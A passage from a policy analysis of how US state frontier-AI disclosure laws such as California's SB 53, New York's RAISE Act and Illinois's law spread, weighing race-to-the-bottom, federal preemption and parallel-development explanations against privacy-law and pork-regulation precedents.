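A longer study supports the theory more clearly. In *The Environmental Race to the Bottom, Revisited*, Konisky and Woods examined 35 years of state enforcement of surface mining and air pollution rules and found the one-sided pattern in both. For mining, the pattern was stronger under Republican presidents. In *An Environmental Race to the Bottom*, Woods (2021) studied state laws that forbid environmental agencies to regulate pollution more strictly than federal law requires, and found that economic competition between states drove the spread of these laws.

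The broadest survey, Carruthers and Lamoreaux's *Regulatory Races* (2016), is more sceptical. They reviewed research on labour, the environment, corporate governance and banking, and argued that a race requires companies to move in response to differences in regulation and governments to set their rules with those moves in mind. They found that both conditions hold only rarely. Politics inside each jurisdiction more often produces a variety of rules, and where rules do converge, it is usually because of imitation or deliberate harmonization.

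These findings conflict less than they seem to. Much of the best evidence for a race comes from enforcement, where officials can ease off without a public vote and a dropped inspection is harder to notice than an amended statute. The research therefore gives some reason to expect downward pressure on frontier AI rules, particularly on how actively states enforce them, but it does not show that competition usually weakens the rules themselves.

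### Leaving, threatening to leave, and the fear of it

Competition for companies can weaken a rule in three ways. Companies may leave, and the government then relaxes the rule to win them back or keep others from leaving. Companies may threaten to leave, and the government makes concessions to keep them. Or lawmakers may expect a strict rule to drive business away and weaken it before any company has made a threat.

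Exit is the easiest to observe because a researcher can count closed offices and check whether an amendment followed. It is also expensive for the company, which may lose staff and customers.

A company can easily threaten to leave, and lawmakers can't easily check whether it means it. In the factory example, the states act on what they believe m to be, rather than its true value. Suppose that only 10% of factories would really move, but companies have persuaded both legislatures that 90% would. Both states weaken their rules. Because the rules still match, no factory has a reason to move, and neither legislature discovers that it was misled. If one state had stayed strict, it would have lost a few factories at most.

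For this reason, a lack of departures is poor evidence against the theory. The theory is also hard to disprove, because its defenders can attribute any weak rule to a hidden fear of exit. A fair test needs a record of who asked for what and when. Warnings that companies might leave California over SB 1047, the state's failed AI safety bill of 2024, are evidence for the theory if lawmakers later dropped the duties that companies had complained about and gave the warnings as a reason.

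Anticipation leaves less evidence because there may be no threat on record, only a bill that was mild from its first draft. The laws that Woods studied are an unusually visible case, since a legislature that passes one restrains its own agencies before they propose any particular rule. Officials' attitudes also provide evidence. *Regulator Attitudes and the Environmental Race to the Bottom Argument* used a survey of state environmental managers and found that they are sensitive to how their decisions affect industry. That sensitivity is consistent with a race to the bottom, but a conscientious regulator would consider costs even without competition from other states.

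Lobbying can also weaken a bill without competition between states. A legislator may accept a company's amendment because the company's lobbyist understands the subject better than the legislator does, or because the amendment is good. The outcome can look like a race to the bottom, but a federal minimum standard would not remove the cause, since the same lobbyists also work in Washington.

### Did states copy Virginia instead of California?

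State privacy law is the closest precedent for frontier AI rules. Congress has passed no comprehensive privacy law, California acted first, and technology companies lobbied in one state after another. Critics of the industry say most states then copied Virginia's weak law instead of California's stronger one.

California passed its Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) in 2018, and at first other states followed it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Copycat CCPA Bills Introduced in States Across Country* found that most early bills in other states copied California's, in Mississippi's case almost word for word. Washington State was the exception and modelled its bill on the European GDPR.

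The Washington bill mattered more than the copies of California's. According to EPIC and U.S. PIRG Education Fund's *State of Privacy 2025* (2025), lobbyists for Amazon, Comcast, Microsoft and others pressed Washington to weaken the bill in 2019. It failed, but the industry adopted it as a template, and Virginia passed a law based on it in 2021. The Next Web (2022) reported that the Virginia law's chief sponsor, Dave Marsden, later said in an interview that an Amazon lobbyist had written the first draft. The model that displaced California's therefore had European origins, but it had become much weaker. By EPIC and U.S. PIRG's account, Virginia's law let companies collect whatever data they liked if they disclosed it in a privacy policy. Consumers had to ask each company separately to delete their data, and they could not sue.

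Virginia's model spread quickly. In 2021, The Markup's *Big Tech Is Pushing States to Pass Privacy Laws* identified 14 states with bills built on the same framework or a weaker one. Indiana, Iowa, Kentucky, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah later adopted versions of it. Kentucky's Senate had passed a stronger bill in 2023, and its sponsor, Whitney Westerfield, recalled that everyone told him to follow Virginia but "no one could explain why Virginia was the model".

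Lobbyists promoted the Utah and Virginia privacy laws in Republican states and the Connecticut and Delaware laws in Democratic ones, according to The Record's *In patchwork of state privacy legislation, tech lobby sees a single battlefield*. Connecticut's law resembles Virginia's but lets people use a browser setting to opt out automatically. Daniel Zolnikov, a Republican state senator in Montana, chose the Connecticut version, and lobbyists wanted to weaken it. He then received testimony from Maryland in which a lobbyist had supported the same text without changes.

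The newest state privacy laws fit the pattern. No state passed a comprehensive privacy law in 2025, but Alabama, Louisiana, Oklahoma and Vermont did in 2026, bringing the total to 23. Morgan Lewis' *New US State Consumer Privacy Laws* (2026) describes all four as generally Virginia-style, with variations. In 2024, Vermont considered a bill that would have let consumers sue, and an industry lobbyist held weekly calls with local business groups to coordinate opposition.

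The basic claim is therefore correct, and it does not depend on the word of campaigners. Nahra, writing for businesses in *Oklahoma Enacts Nation's Twentieth State Comprehensive Privacy Law*, says that Oklahoma's law generally follows the standard model of most states other than California. Campaigners at EPIC similarly say in *Oklahoma, Alabama enact weak privacy laws* (2026) that it resembles Virginia's.

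Some versions of the claim are overstated, however. Color of Change's *The Tech Industry Playbook To Pass Weak, Ineffectual State 'Privacy' Laws* (2025) classes the laws of 17 states as industry-drafted, excepting only those of California and Maryland. This grouping hides large differences among the 17. EPIC and U.S. PIRG scored the first 19 state laws, and a selection of their results shows the range.

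| State | Score | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| California | 69 | B+ |
| Maryland | 52 | B- |
| Colorado | 42 | C+ |
| New Jersey | 36 | C |
| Connecticut | 22 | D |
| Virginia | 11 | F |
| Iowa | 4 | F |

Colorado and New Jersey scored more than three times as high as Virginia, although Color of Change counts all three as industry-drafted. The scores also reflect what the two groups campaign for, including a right for consumers to sue. *The State of Privacy* (2026), by ITIF, a think tank that wants a federal privacy law, recommends leaving that right out because it would expose companies to the cost of meritless lawsuits. On that view, some of what the groups score as weakness is good policy, so the spread of Virginia's model may make laws laxer without making results worse.

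The states that copied Virginia's weak law did not lower an existing standard either, since they had no comprehensive privacy law before. Some have since tightened their laws, and so has Virginia. In 2024 Maryland limited data collection to what a company reasonably needs to provide the service a customer requested, and banned the sale of sensitive data. In 2025 Oregon banned the sale of precise location data and of data about children under 16. Perkins Coie's *Oklahoma and Alabama Headline a Busy Spring for Privacy Legislation* (2026) reports that Utah, Kentucky and Virginia all expanded their protections for specific types of data. Moore & Van Allen's *Privacy in Bloom* (2026) reports that Virginia moved to ban sales of precise location data.

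Companies' ability to relocate can't explain why Virginia's model of privacy law prevailed, because a state privacy law, like the GDPR, still binds a company that moves its offices elsewhere. Fear of economic damage played some part, since lobbyists told legislators that stronger protections would hurt their states' economies. EPIC and U.S. PIRG also cite a count of 445 lobbyists and lobbying firms that represented the big technology companies and their trade groups in 31 states in 2021 and 2022.

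The lobbyists pressed hardest for consistency, asking states to pass matching laws because they are easier to follow. Sara Love, who sponsored Maryland's law, found this persuasive until she considered how companies already adjust to different rules across the Atlantic. In Bradford's theory, companies' wish for a single standard spreads the strictest rule, but in the privacy campaigns it helped spread a weaker one, because companies could treat Californians differently from everyone else and still influence what other states adopted.

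*The Race to the Middle (2025)* explains these events better than a contest to attract companies does. It argues that states converge on mainstream rules, partly because companies want laws they already know and partly because an unremarkable law is less likely to provoke federal intervention. Privacy law is therefore good evidence that a first mover can lose control of the model that others copy, but weak evidence that states weaken rules to win companies from one another.

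### What the view predicts for frontier disclosure

A disclosure duty that applies to any company selling in a state is as hard to avoid by relocating as a privacy law is. A company that moved its headquarters from San Francisco to Texas would still have to publish its safety framework if it kept serving Californians. A duty that applied only where a company trains its models would be much easier to avoid.

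Tying the disclosure duty to sales therefore removes most of a company's reason to leave a state, but the company can still threaten to put its next office or data centre in a friendlier one. The move would not free it from the duty, but the state would lose the jobs and taxes, and legislators may prefer not to find out whether the company is serious. Anticipation also remains a source of pressure, because a governor may worry that the state is getting a reputation for hostility to technology, or that regulation will help foreign competitors, regardless of whether the duty depends on where a company sells or where it has offices.

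These pressures should be strongest where the developers are. California could lose a great deal of AI employment and tax revenue. Illinois, where none of the largest developers has its headquarters, has less to lose, and it went furthest by requiring an outside audit. This is consistent with the view that fear of losing companies restrains legislators, though a single case can't establish it.

If the view is right, companies would threaten to leave mainly over expensive duties, such as audits, mandatory safeguards and liability for harm, because a threat to leave over a framework that a company already publishes is hardly believable. Lawmakers would cut those duties before a bill passes or postpone them afterwards, and the laws that survive would mostly require what the large developers were already doing. The EU's delays to parts of its AI Act and Colorado's rewrite of its AI law fit this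 pattern, provided that fear of losing companies helped to cause them. The view also predicts that later states will copy the mildest existing law, and that enforcement will be gentle even where the text is strict.

The view would be hard to defend if states kept adding costly duties over developers' objections and then enforced them. Illinois's audit requirement is a useful test because developers still have more than a year to seek its repeal before it takes effect.

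## The view that one national rule should replace state rules

Some opponents of state AI laws agree that California's rules reach the whole country and object to them for that reason. Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”* (2025), "Sacramento and Albany should not be dictating AI policy for the entire nation." Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* describes the same effect without alarm, saying that companies are unlikely to keep different safety practices in different states, so the law "effectively establishes a national compliance standard".

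The dispute is about whether one state should have that much influence. Americans often defend state lawmaking by calling the states laboratories, where one state tries a policy and the others learn from the result. Thierer argued that this fails when companies everywhere have to follow the most aggressive state's rules. Texas could decide to leave frontier developers alone, but if Texans still used models made under California's rules, nobody would learn how the lighter policy works.

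### Frazier's argument from training runs

Kevin Frazier, a fellow in AI law at the University of Texas, testified at the same House hearing in September 2025. His written testimony, *Submitted Statement of Kevin Frazier* (2025), rests on three principles that he attributed to the Constitution's founders. The first is that only the federal government handles threats to the country's security and economic stability, and inaction by Congress doesn't entitle the states to step in. The second is that a state's authority ends at its border, however large its economy. The third is that people should consent to the laws they live under, and Texans can't consent to California's laws because they have no vote there.

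Most state laws have some effect elsewhere, but Frazier argued that AI is different because a developer can't make a separate model for each state. In *A First Principles Resolution to Distribution of AI Policy Authority*, he contrasted AI with pork production. California bans the sale of pork from pigs kept in tight confinement, and he wrote that farmers can afford to build new pens to satisfy Californians. A training run may last several months, and Frazier called training two frontier models "a billion dollar undertaking". Models trained to meet different states' requirements will also differ from one another. Since no laboratory can afford 50 training runs, each will train one model, and any change that a state forces on the training will reach users in every other state and abroad.

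This objection rests on Bradford's condition of non-divisibility. In Siegmann and Anderljung's inequality, a second version costs so much that the developer always keeps a single version. Frazier worries that this version will arrive later and that people outside the regulating state will bear much of the burden. He wants Congress to govern how companies develop frontier models and the states to regulate how people use them.

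Frazier's main example of a national danger is AI that helps someone make a biological weapon. This danger is a good reason for a federal rule, much like Revesz's exception for pollution that crosses state lines. But the concern with pollution was that a state would be too lax because other states bore the harm, whereas Frazier wants Congress to stop states from being too strict.

### Compliance costs and competition with China

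President Trump made a similar case in an executive order of December 2025, printed in the Federal Register (2025). He complained that state laws create 50 different regulatory regimes, which are particularly hard on start-ups, and that some of these laws regulate beyond state borders. He also said the country was "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" in AI. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked Congress to bar states from regulating AI development, which it called "an inherently interstate phenomenon". States would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety, their zoning powers, and control over their own use of AI.

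Thierer thought America would harm itself by allowing a patchwork of state laws while competing with China, which he named as the main rival. He added that federal officials have technical expertise and classified intelligence that state officials lack. For a risk such as biological weapons, this is a better argument than the one about expense, because some of the evidence may be secret. He wanted the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the federal standards institute, to oversee the safety of frontier models.

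The concern for start-ups doesn't fit frontier disclosure laws well, because their main duties apply only to companies with large revenues. Thierer also warned that states could end up with dozens of definitions of "high risk" AI or a "consequential decision". Those terms come from laws on automated decisions, such as Colorado's, while the three frontier laws have most of their definitions in common with each other.

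### What the Supreme Court decided about pork

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce between the states. Courts have inferred that it also forbids some state laws that burden this commerce, even when Congress has passed no law on the matter. This limit, called the dormant Commerce Clause, is the usual legal basis for the claim that one state may not regulate beyond its borders.

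The Supreme Court tested that claim in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). The case concerned Proposition 12, which Californians approved in 2018 with about 63% of the vote. It bans the sale in California of whole pork from breeding pigs kept without room to lie down, stand up or turn around, or from those pigs' offspring. California imports almost all of its pork, so most of the initial cost fell on producers elsewhere. The producers conceded that the law treated Californian farmers no better than others. The opinions on FindLaw show that they relied on two other arguments.

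In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, the pork producers argued that a state law is almost automatically invalid if its practical effect is to control commerce outside the state. All nine justices rejected this. Justice Neil Gorsuch pointed out that many state laws, perhaps most, influence behaviour elsewhere, including income taxes, environmental laws and libel laws. Denning (2023) summarised the result as "Extraterritoriality Is Dead, Long Live the Dormant Commerce Clause".

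The producers also relied on a balancing test from an older case, *Pike v. Bruce Church*. Under that test, a court strikes down a law if its burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits. They lost again, by five votes to four. Four justices in the majority found that the producers had not shown a substantial burden. The fifth, Amy Coney Barrett, thought the burden could be substantial but said judges could not weigh it against the benefits Californians saw in the law. Six justices kept the test for future cases.

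This leaves opponents of state AI laws with a narrower claim than Frazier's. They would have to show that a law's burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefit, not merely that a Californian law changes what people in Ohio receive. The venture capital firm a16z, which invests in AI companies, argues in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* that some state proposals impose costs on interstate commerce that substantially outweigh their benefits and leave developers few options. That argument would be hard to make against a disclosure law that costs little to comply with, especially one meant to prevent mass deaths.

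Frazier argues that pork differs from AI because Proposition 12 did not force farmers to change their entire production process. The ruling partly supports him, since Gorsuch wrote that producers could give all their pigs more space, keep pork bound for California separate or leave the market. But Justice Brett Kavanaugh, dissenting in part, thought that separating pigs by destination was "practically all but impossible". Hord (2025), in written testimony to Congress for the pork industry, complained that farmers must raise the entire hog to California's standard even though the law covers only some of the meat. If they are right, California's law survived even though pork production was also hard to divide by market.

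Frazier's appeal to the equal sovereignty of the states has a similar problem. Gorsuch, writing for three justices, used the same principle to defend Proposition 12. He argued that if a law became suspect because the state's market was too valuable to leave, voters in small states would have more power to regulate sales than voters in large ones.

The ruling does not weaken the case for a federal law. Gorsuch wrote that if the pork industry needed a single national rule, its producers were free to ask Congress for one. The producers were still seeking one in July 2025, when Hord warned of a "regulatory patchwork."

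The federal government has not always relied on the argument that state AI laws affect other states. When the Justice Department moved in April 2026 to join the AI company xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's algorithmic discrimination law, it alleged a violation of equal protection. Its complaint did not mention effects on other states, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

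### Training rules and disclosure rules

The main step in Frazier's argument is about rules on how a company builds a model, but a disclosure law mostly requires the company to write a document, publish it and follow it. A developer can train one model and publish one framework, detailed enough for New York, for all three states.

Critics of California's law have described it similarly. Out of Control's *More on SB 53*, a newsletter post that finds several faults with the bill, concedes that it left out SB 1047's rules on how companies develop models. Semafor's *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks* quotes an analyst who complained, in a piece for a technology trade group, that the bill "penalizes the absence of paperwork, not tangible harm". Those who want stricter rules agree that it demands little. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate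 As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that a company could write that it does essentially nothing about these risks because it considers them unimportant.

Frazier would even let states "specify disclosure obligations in specific contexts". He probably meant particular uses of AI rather than safety frameworks, since he leaves the regulation of AI development to Congress. In the R Street Institute's *Congress Should Lead on AI Policy, Not the States*, he and Thierer called the California and New York frontier laws "more moderate" than earlier versions, and accepted that some state rules may not change the model that other states receive. But they thought it was hard to tell which rules those are, and they still objected to two states setting standards for laboratories elsewhere.

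They are partly right about the difficulty. If a company promises in its framework to test for a dangerous capability before release, slow tests will delay the model for everyone. But the company chose that promise and can revise it. The argument from training runs applies better to the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025, which would have required developers to implement safeguards against unreasonable risks of critical harm before releasing a model.

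Another reply is that disclosure rules make later control more likely. Once a state has an office that receives developers' reports, its legislature can easily add further duties. The Out of Control post predicted that if large companies commonly customised other companies' frontier models, California would try to regulate those companies too. It also warned small developers not to rely on their exemption, because the legislature had written that small developers might need "additional legislation" in future.

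Events partly support this. Illinois added a yearly audit to the shared template, and New York's new office can write further rules. But neither step regulates how companies train models, and Congress could forbid state rules on training while keeping state rules on disclosure.

### What differing rules cost

Differences between states can be expensive even if the rules concern only documents. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group that CFO Dive says lobbies for Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, compared the two states' texts in *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025). California set the casualty threshold for a catastrophe at 50, and New York set it at 100. New York's maximum fines were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, while California's maximum was $1 million. New York also set a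 shorter deadline for reporting incidents.

New York's amendments of March 2026 removed the difference over casualties and most of the difference over fines. The reporting deadlines still differ but don't conflict, because a developer can meet both by reporting to both states within 72 hours. The developer still has to track each state's forms, offices and later amendments, and it may need to correct an early report to New York once it knows more.

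The closest estimates of the burden of such reporting concern a rule that the Commerce Department proposed under President Biden. It would have required developers of advanced models and owners of large computing clusters to report every quarter. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US*, reports that the department expected 5,000 hours of work a year across at most 15 companies, or about 333 hours each. Trade groups called this far too low. Rinehart asked three chatbots to estimate the first year's work for one company, and their answers ranged from 280 to 1,140 hours. The chief executive of a cryptocurrency payments company put the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 a year per company.

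These figures are unreliable and cover a different rule, but they give a rough sense of scale. A developer that paid the highest figure once for each of the three states would spend about $2.4 million a year. That is about 0.5% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold, and a smaller share for the largest developers. Illinois's audit would add to the cost. An expense of this size is unlikely to decide a race with China, although delays to a model's release could matter more than the direct cost.

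Other estimates are much larger. CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) estimates that preemption would improve the federal budget by $600 billion by 2035, including $561 billion in extra tax revenue. To get the revenue figure, the trade group took a forecast that AI will raise GDP by 1.5% by 2035 and attributed the whole gain to preemption, which assumes that AI would add nothing to the economy while state laws remained. Another CCIA calculation put the total benefit at up to $269 billion. Both estimates cover all state AI regulation, so neither shows the cost of disclosure rules alone.

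In *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision*, Frazier and Thierer cite a forecast of more than 30,000 lost jobs and $5.5 billion in lost output from Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. No one has measured how much the differences among the three frontier laws add to developers' costs.

### Congress has passed no replacement

The states reply that Congress has passed nothing to replace their laws. The best-known attempt at preemption would have virtually eliminated state laws aimed at AI and replaced them "with nothing", in the words of LawAI, a legal research institute. The Senate removed that provision from a budget bill in 2025 by 99 votes to 1. Had it passed, developers would have faced one national policy but no legal duty to publish a safety framework.

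SB 53 overrides local rules (Kilpatrick Townsend, 2025), so California accepts the case for uniformity within its own borders. But the legislature set a statewide rule when it barred cities from writing their own.

Supporters of preemption differ over whether Congress should do the same. Frazier and Thierer suggest that it could "easily federalize those standards" by letting the Center for AI Standards and Innovation establish similar guidelines, although these would not necessarily be binding. Trump's 2025 order directed a federal regulator to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models, but the White House's 2026 recommendations to Congress contain no disclosure duty for frontier developers. Anyone who objects only to states making national policy should be willing to accept California's disclosure duties as federal law. Rejecting the federal version too requires an objection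 to the duties themselves, beyond the patchwork argument.

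## The view that regulators and companies settled on a shared minimum

Laura Caroli and Aalok Mehta argue that governments and companies worked out similar frontier AI rules in parallel between late 2023 and 2025, with advice from many of the same people, and kept what nearly everyone could accept. On this account, the rules neither spread from one large market nor weakened under competition. The Washington think tank CSIS published their argument in *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules up to June 2026.

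They compare nine texts. Six are state bills: the laws of California, New York and Illinois, California's failed SB 1047, and pending bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. The others are the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, a set of commitments that companies made at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and a proposal by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Caroli and Mehta find four duties in all nine. A developer must:

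- adopt a safety framework;
- assess the risks of its models;
- take measures to reduce those risks;
- publish the framework, with redactions where necessary.

The texts agree much less on which companies, models and harms these duties cover. SB 1047 would also have bound auditors and the owners of large computing clusters. The European Code covers large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, which the state bills leave out. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed three models above the American threshold of 10^26 operations and about fifteen more above the European threshold of 10^25. On those figures, the EU covers about six times as many models. The list is probably incomplete, because all three models above the American threshold came from OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic also considers itself covered by California's law and has published a framework to comply with it.

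Even on reducing risks, the rules agree less than the list suggests. A company that signs the European Code must add safeguards if it finds a risk unacceptable. According to a September 2025 bill analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, California's law only requires a large developer to explain whether and how it reduces risks, and then do what it said.

Caroli and Mehta call the process that produced the four duties a "coevolution" and doubt that a Brussels effect explains it. Only a handful of companies can afford to train frontier models, so legislators in Brussels, Sacramento and Albany heard from mostly the same companies. Many of the same campaign groups, some funded by the same philanthropists, took part on both sides of the Atlantic. Legislators in different states also coordinated their bills.

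### How the common elements developed

Safety frameworks began outside government. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first framework that September. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), in most frameworks the company promises stronger safeguards once tests show that a model has crossed a threshold of dangerous capability. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

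The computing threshold came from the US government a few weeks later. President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 (Federal Register, 2023) required companies to report to the government on how they trained powerful models, how they protected the weights, and how the models did in safety tests. The order applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if they were trained mainly on biological sequence data. These thresholds were temporary, until the Commerce Department could write a better definition. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records, but the 10^26 threshold is now in three state laws. According to CSIS, the EU's negotiators also used Biden's threshold as a benchmark, though they settled on a tenth of it.

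In May 2024, sixteen companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East signed the Seoul commitments, and four more joined later. The text, copied in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), contains most of what later became law. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to define when a severe risk would become intolerable and explain how the company would keep the risk below that point. Each company also promised not to develop or release a model at all if it could not do so. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the commitments but said that regulation would "obviously" have to accompany them, in a statement quoted by Tech Monitor.

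The promises had some effect. METR's first comparison, in August 2024, covered three companies' frameworks, and its December 2025 edition covered twelve. No state disclosure law had yet taken effect, so the increase supports the claim that the practice came before the American laws. But the December 2025 edition includes only ten of the sixteen original signatories. IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu were missing ten months after the deadline they had accepted.

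When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, he asked three academic and policy leaders what to do instead, and their advice gave California's legislators a more direct source. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) published the result, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, in June 2025. They recommended public disclosure, whistleblower protection, outside evaluation and an incident reporting system. They observed that many companies had already published safety frameworks, and that disclosure would cost little because companies already produced much of the relevant information for internal use. They also advised California to harmonise its rules with those elsewhere to spare companies duplicate work. The Assembly committee wrote that SB 53 "seeks to implement the report's recommendations".

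The legislature did not follow all of the advice. Bommasani and colleagues warned against using ordinary measures of company size to decide which developers a law covers, because small developers can build influential and risky models. They gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. But SB 53 reserves its main duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

On 7 July 2025, while California was still debating the bill, Anthropic published *The need for transparency in Frontier AI*, which proposed a law that could work "at the federal, state, or international level". The largest developers would have to publish a safety framework, certify that they were following it, and publish a summary of their tests with each new model. Lying about compliance would be illegal. Anthropic compared the required framework to its own and to those of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft,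 so the proposal would have turned an existing practice into a legal duty.

Several people worked on both the European and the Californian texts. Bengio supported SB 1047, reviewed a draft of the California Report, and chaired the European working group on technical risk mitigation. Rishi Bommasani, one of the California Report's two lead writers, was vice-chair of the Code's working group on transparency. Anka Reuel of Stanford University helped write the California Report. Markus Anderljung, who co-wrote the 2022 forecast of a Brussels effect in AI, reviewed the report. Reuel and Anderljung both chaired part of the work on the Code's safety chapter, according to the talk *The EU Code of Practice*.

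These overlaps make parallel development plausible, but they are equally consistent with influence. An expert who helps write a European rule and then recommends a similar one in California has carried the rule from one place to the other. Siegmann and Anderljung counted such imitation as part of the Brussels effect. Caroli and Mehta have a stronger case when they doubt that the EU's market power forced anyone to copy its rules.

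### What the laws added to existing practice

In 2025, researchers at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative compared several companies' published frameworks with the safety and security measures in the European Code. CSIS reports that they found a great deal of alignment and concluded that the emerging regimes were meaningfully coherent worldwide. Marta Ziosi, another of the Code's chairs, worked at the same initiative, so it was not fully independent of the Code. But AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* also describes the Code's required framework as similar to the ones companies already had.

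Other assessments are much less favourable to the companies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) found that their safety practices fell below the standard in the Code, with too little independent oversight and too few measurable thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%.

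Both sets of findings can be true, because a company can address every subject in the Code and still promise little on each. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), for example, companies' frameworks set risk thresholds, but typically not explicit numerical ones like those used in aviation and nuclear power. The Oxford comparison is therefore good evidence that the Code's drafters and the companies had the same kind of document in mind, but weaker evidence that the Code contained no new demands.

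The shared minimum in the American laws requires less than many companies had already promised about holding back dangerous models, at least in their written policies. By METR's count, nine of the twelve frameworks set conditions under which the company would halt a release, and eight set conditions for halting development. None of the three state laws requires a developer to hold back a dangerous model. In 2025, New York's legislature passed a ban on releasing such models, but the final law left it out. The laws require more than companies had offered on incident reporting, since neither the Seoul commitments nor Anthropic's 2025 proposal would have made developers report incidents to an authority.

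If legislators mostly wrote down what companies were already doing, the similarity of their laws is no evidence that a market with strict rules led other states to tighten theirs. Legislators in each state could have started from the same company documents and written much the same text without knowing about California's law. The lack of tougher duties also does not by itself show a race to the bottom, because legislators who never meant to go beyond existing practice did not give up stricter rules.

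A law that changes nothing when it takes effect can still matter later, because companies may abandon a voluntary framework once it becomes harder to follow. Suppose a company's tests show that its new model is dangerous just as a competitor is about to release its own. Without a law, the company could stop publishing its test results and risk only its reputation. Anthropic, whatever its commercial interest, gave this as a reason for legislation, saying that a legal duty would prevent companies from withdrawing their disclosures as models became more powerful.

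The state laws provide only part of that protection. They protect the practice of publishing frameworks better than the content of those frameworks, because a developer may still replace a demanding framework with a weaker one, and it is hard to show that a company has broken a vague promise.

### Telling a common origin from influence

Identical arbitrary numbers in two laws are better evidence of copying than similar general requirements. Experts working separately might all recommend that developers assess risks and publish a framework, but they are much less likely to choose the same arbitrary numbers.

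The shared thresholds suggest that other states copied California. By March 2026 New York had replaced its threshold of 100 casualties with California's 50, and its test of at least $100 million in computing cost for a model with California's test of $500 million in company revenue. Illinois and the Massachusetts bill use the same figures. The revenue figure is especially strong evidence because it came out of bargaining in Sacramento, where legislators had raised it from $100 million to meet opponents' objections. Anthropic had also suggested a cut-off of around $100 million. New York could not have taken the higher figure from the companies' frameworks or the California Report.

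In their own account for CSIS, Caroli and Mehta suggest that the final version of SB 53 created a "lock-in effect", after which the New York and Massachusetts bills quickly moved towards it. That is de jure spread, which does not fit well with a general theory of parallel development.

The order of events makes it less clear that California led. New York's legislature passed its bill three months before Newsom signed SB 53, and Davis Wright Tremaine said the Californian law mirrored it. California may have taken the general design from New York before New York took the detailed wording from California. Drafting records would help to settle this, especially if they showed which bill's text legislators were working from when they made each change.

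The European and American rules share far fewer details than the three states' laws do. The computing thresholds differ by a factor of ten, the EU has no revenue threshold, and its definitions of risk and of a serious incident are much broader. California's 15-day deadline for reporting incidents may be an exception, since it matches the longest deadline in the European Code, but a single round number could easily be a coincidence. Caroli and Mehta's explanation therefore fits the resemblance between Europe and America better than the resemblance among the three states.

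The laws have begun to influence some of what companies and their advisers write, although company practice may have shaped the laws first. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template for developers that need to write a framework, draws mainly on the European Code and only secondarily on existing company policies. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) proposed new rules for developers that train models above 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research. The compute threshold matches the EU's, and the $500 million threshold matches California's.

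The timing also supports this view. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. But more capable models would also have given them reason to write more. A comparison with developers the laws don't cover would test whether the laws were the cause. They would be the more likely cause if only the covered companies wrote more, whereas equal growth in the other developers' frameworks over the same months would suggest a shared professional norm.

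The institute also asked Anthropic to reverse a change in version 3.0 of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Revisions like this offer another way to test whether the laws affect what companies do, because American law requires only some of what companies have promised. If developers abandon their promises to halt a dangerous release but keep publishing frameworks and test results, the laws are probably the reason they still publish. If they keep doing both, the laws may add little to what companies would do anyway.

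## Whether disclosure can be confined to one jurisdiction

The four views differ first on the practical question of whether a developer can disclose something to Californians and keep it from everyone else. If it can, California's rule may never reach anyone outside the state, and the complaint that California is making national policy is much weaker. The answer varies by duty. Under the cost inequality, a firm keeps one version of a product when the cost of running a second version, D, exceeds the cost of extending the compliant version to its other customers, q × (c + r).

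### Documents on a website

Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025) lists the law's main duties as publishing a safety framework and a model report, and filing risk assessments and incident reports with the California Office of Emergency Services.

For the two publications, c in the inequality is zero because a page already published for readers in California costs the company nothing extra to show to readers in Ohio. The page may reveal something useful to competitors, but they can read the Californian version from any state, so r is also zero. To keep a separate version for other states, the company would have to do at least some work to block visitors by location, and any Californian could still repost the original. The company therefore keeps one version however few of its customers live in California, whereas the imaginary carmaker did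 so only once strict states made up almost 30% of its sales.

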